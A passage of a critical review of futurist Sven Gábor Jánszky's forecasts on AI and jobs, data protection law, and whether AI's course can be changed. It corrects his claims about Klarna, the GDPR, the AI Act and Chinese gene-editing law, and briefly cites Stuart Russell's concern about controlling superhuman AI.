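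One of the slides' examples is also wrong. According to the slides, the payment company Klarna used AI to handle 2.3 million customer requests in 2023 and dismissed 700 employees. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million requests in its first month and was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. It did not report dismissing 700 people as a result, and in 2025 it began recruiting human customer service staff again.

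In 5 Sterne Redner's *New trend analysis from 2b AHEAD*, Jánszky expects humans and machines to be colleagues in 2030. People will step in when something unforeseen happens or the technology fails. In 2035, he expects technology to lead "inevitably" to mass unemployment unless people work less, perhaps four hours a day or two days a week. He looks forward to working less and says he won't be bored.

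"Inevitably" is too strong. Earlier machines destroyed many jobs, but they also made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on things that other people had to make or do. That could stop happening if AI learns the new jobs as quickly as they appear, which is more plausible now than in 2015 because agents have improved. Whether paid work runs out would then depend on how many tasks people still do better than AI, or customers still want a person to do.

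He also says little about income. Someone who goes from five eight-hour days a week to two needs two and a half times the hourly wage to earn the same. AI may make the economy productive enough to pay for that, but the gains would go first to the owners of the machines. Governments or unions would have to secure a share for employees, and he offers no plan for this in the interview.

### Data protection and the laws he considers outdated

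Jánszky divides data into static data (such as a name and address), real-time data (such as a person's mood during a conversation) and forecast data, which AI derives from the other two. He considers real-time and forecast data far more valuable than static data. A call centre, for example, can work out how a caller feels from their voice and steer the conversation accordingly. In his view, neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor its AI Act protects such data, because both are based on ideas from around 2000.

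He is right about the value of these data but mostly wrong about the laws. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including location data, however briefly it stays relevant. It defines "profiling" as automated processing that evaluates a person, in particular to "analyse or predict" aspects such as health, preferences, behaviour or movements. It also restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work.

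He has a point with his call-centre example. The AI Act's ban protects the employee's voice, but the customer's is covered only by weaker rules. People also find it much harder to learn what a company's software has predicted about them than to ask for a stored address. These gaps in protection and enforcement don't show that lawmakers overlooked forecasts.

In the handout, Jánszky predicts that people will release their data but still be able to view, correct and delete it with a few clicks. The GDPR has given Europeans the right to see, correct and in many cases delete their data since 2018, probably about two years before he wrote this. Companies often make these rights tedious to use, so it is still fair to demand that a few clicks be enough.

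### Can anyone change the course of AI?

"None of us, neither I nor the audience, can change this development," Jánszky told d.velop, much as he had written in the handout. He again named large companies as a driving force. Lepore (2025), in *Longevity*, sums up a similar message from Jánszky's congress that May, that nobody can slow down life extension, AI replicas or brain-computer interfaces, so people must catch up.

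According to the Bechtle slides, AI is coming because it is cheaper and better, and a company that refuses to use it will lose customers to a competitor that does. This is a serious argument for the medium-sized firms in his audience.

The largest technology firms and governments are in a different position, and a law can bind all competitors at once. In 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon stopped selling its version to American police. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month, until OpenAI gave users more information and a way to object to the use of their data. These decisions changed which products people could buy and on what terms, though they did not stop AI.

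One of Jánszky's own forecasts has the same difficulty. In the handout, he predicts that by 2030 there will be a significant business in which German women travel to China and return pregnant with a "designer baby", guaranteed healthy. If he meant gene-edited embryos, that business would now be illegal, because China made implanting them a crime in 2021. A Chinese court had already jailed the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for creating the first gene-edited children.

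Jánszky attributes people's fears to their character. He told d.velop that some people welcome a future in which AI does the work because they trust others to use the free time creatively. Others expect people to become bored and degenerate, and he says this group has a negative view of humanity and distrusts other people. That may describe the fear of idleness, but people who trust each other can still distrust the machines or the companies that own them.

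The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, is a good example. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), he recalled that when the book first appeared, he assumed researchers would find ways to prevent the risks, with real guarantees, once those risks became visible. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he reconsidered where the field was heading and grew worried about systems more powerful than humans that humans could not control. His concern is an unsolved technical problem, which a higher opinion of human nature would not solve.

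We found no statement by Jánszky about losing control of AI or about AI safety research, and no new forecast from 2026. He comes closest to discussing control of AI in the handout, in a passage about intuition. He writes that he is proud of his own intuition but can bear to see it lose value if something better replaces it and if "wir Menschen diese Entwicklung gestalten und kontrollieren" ("we humans shape and control this development").
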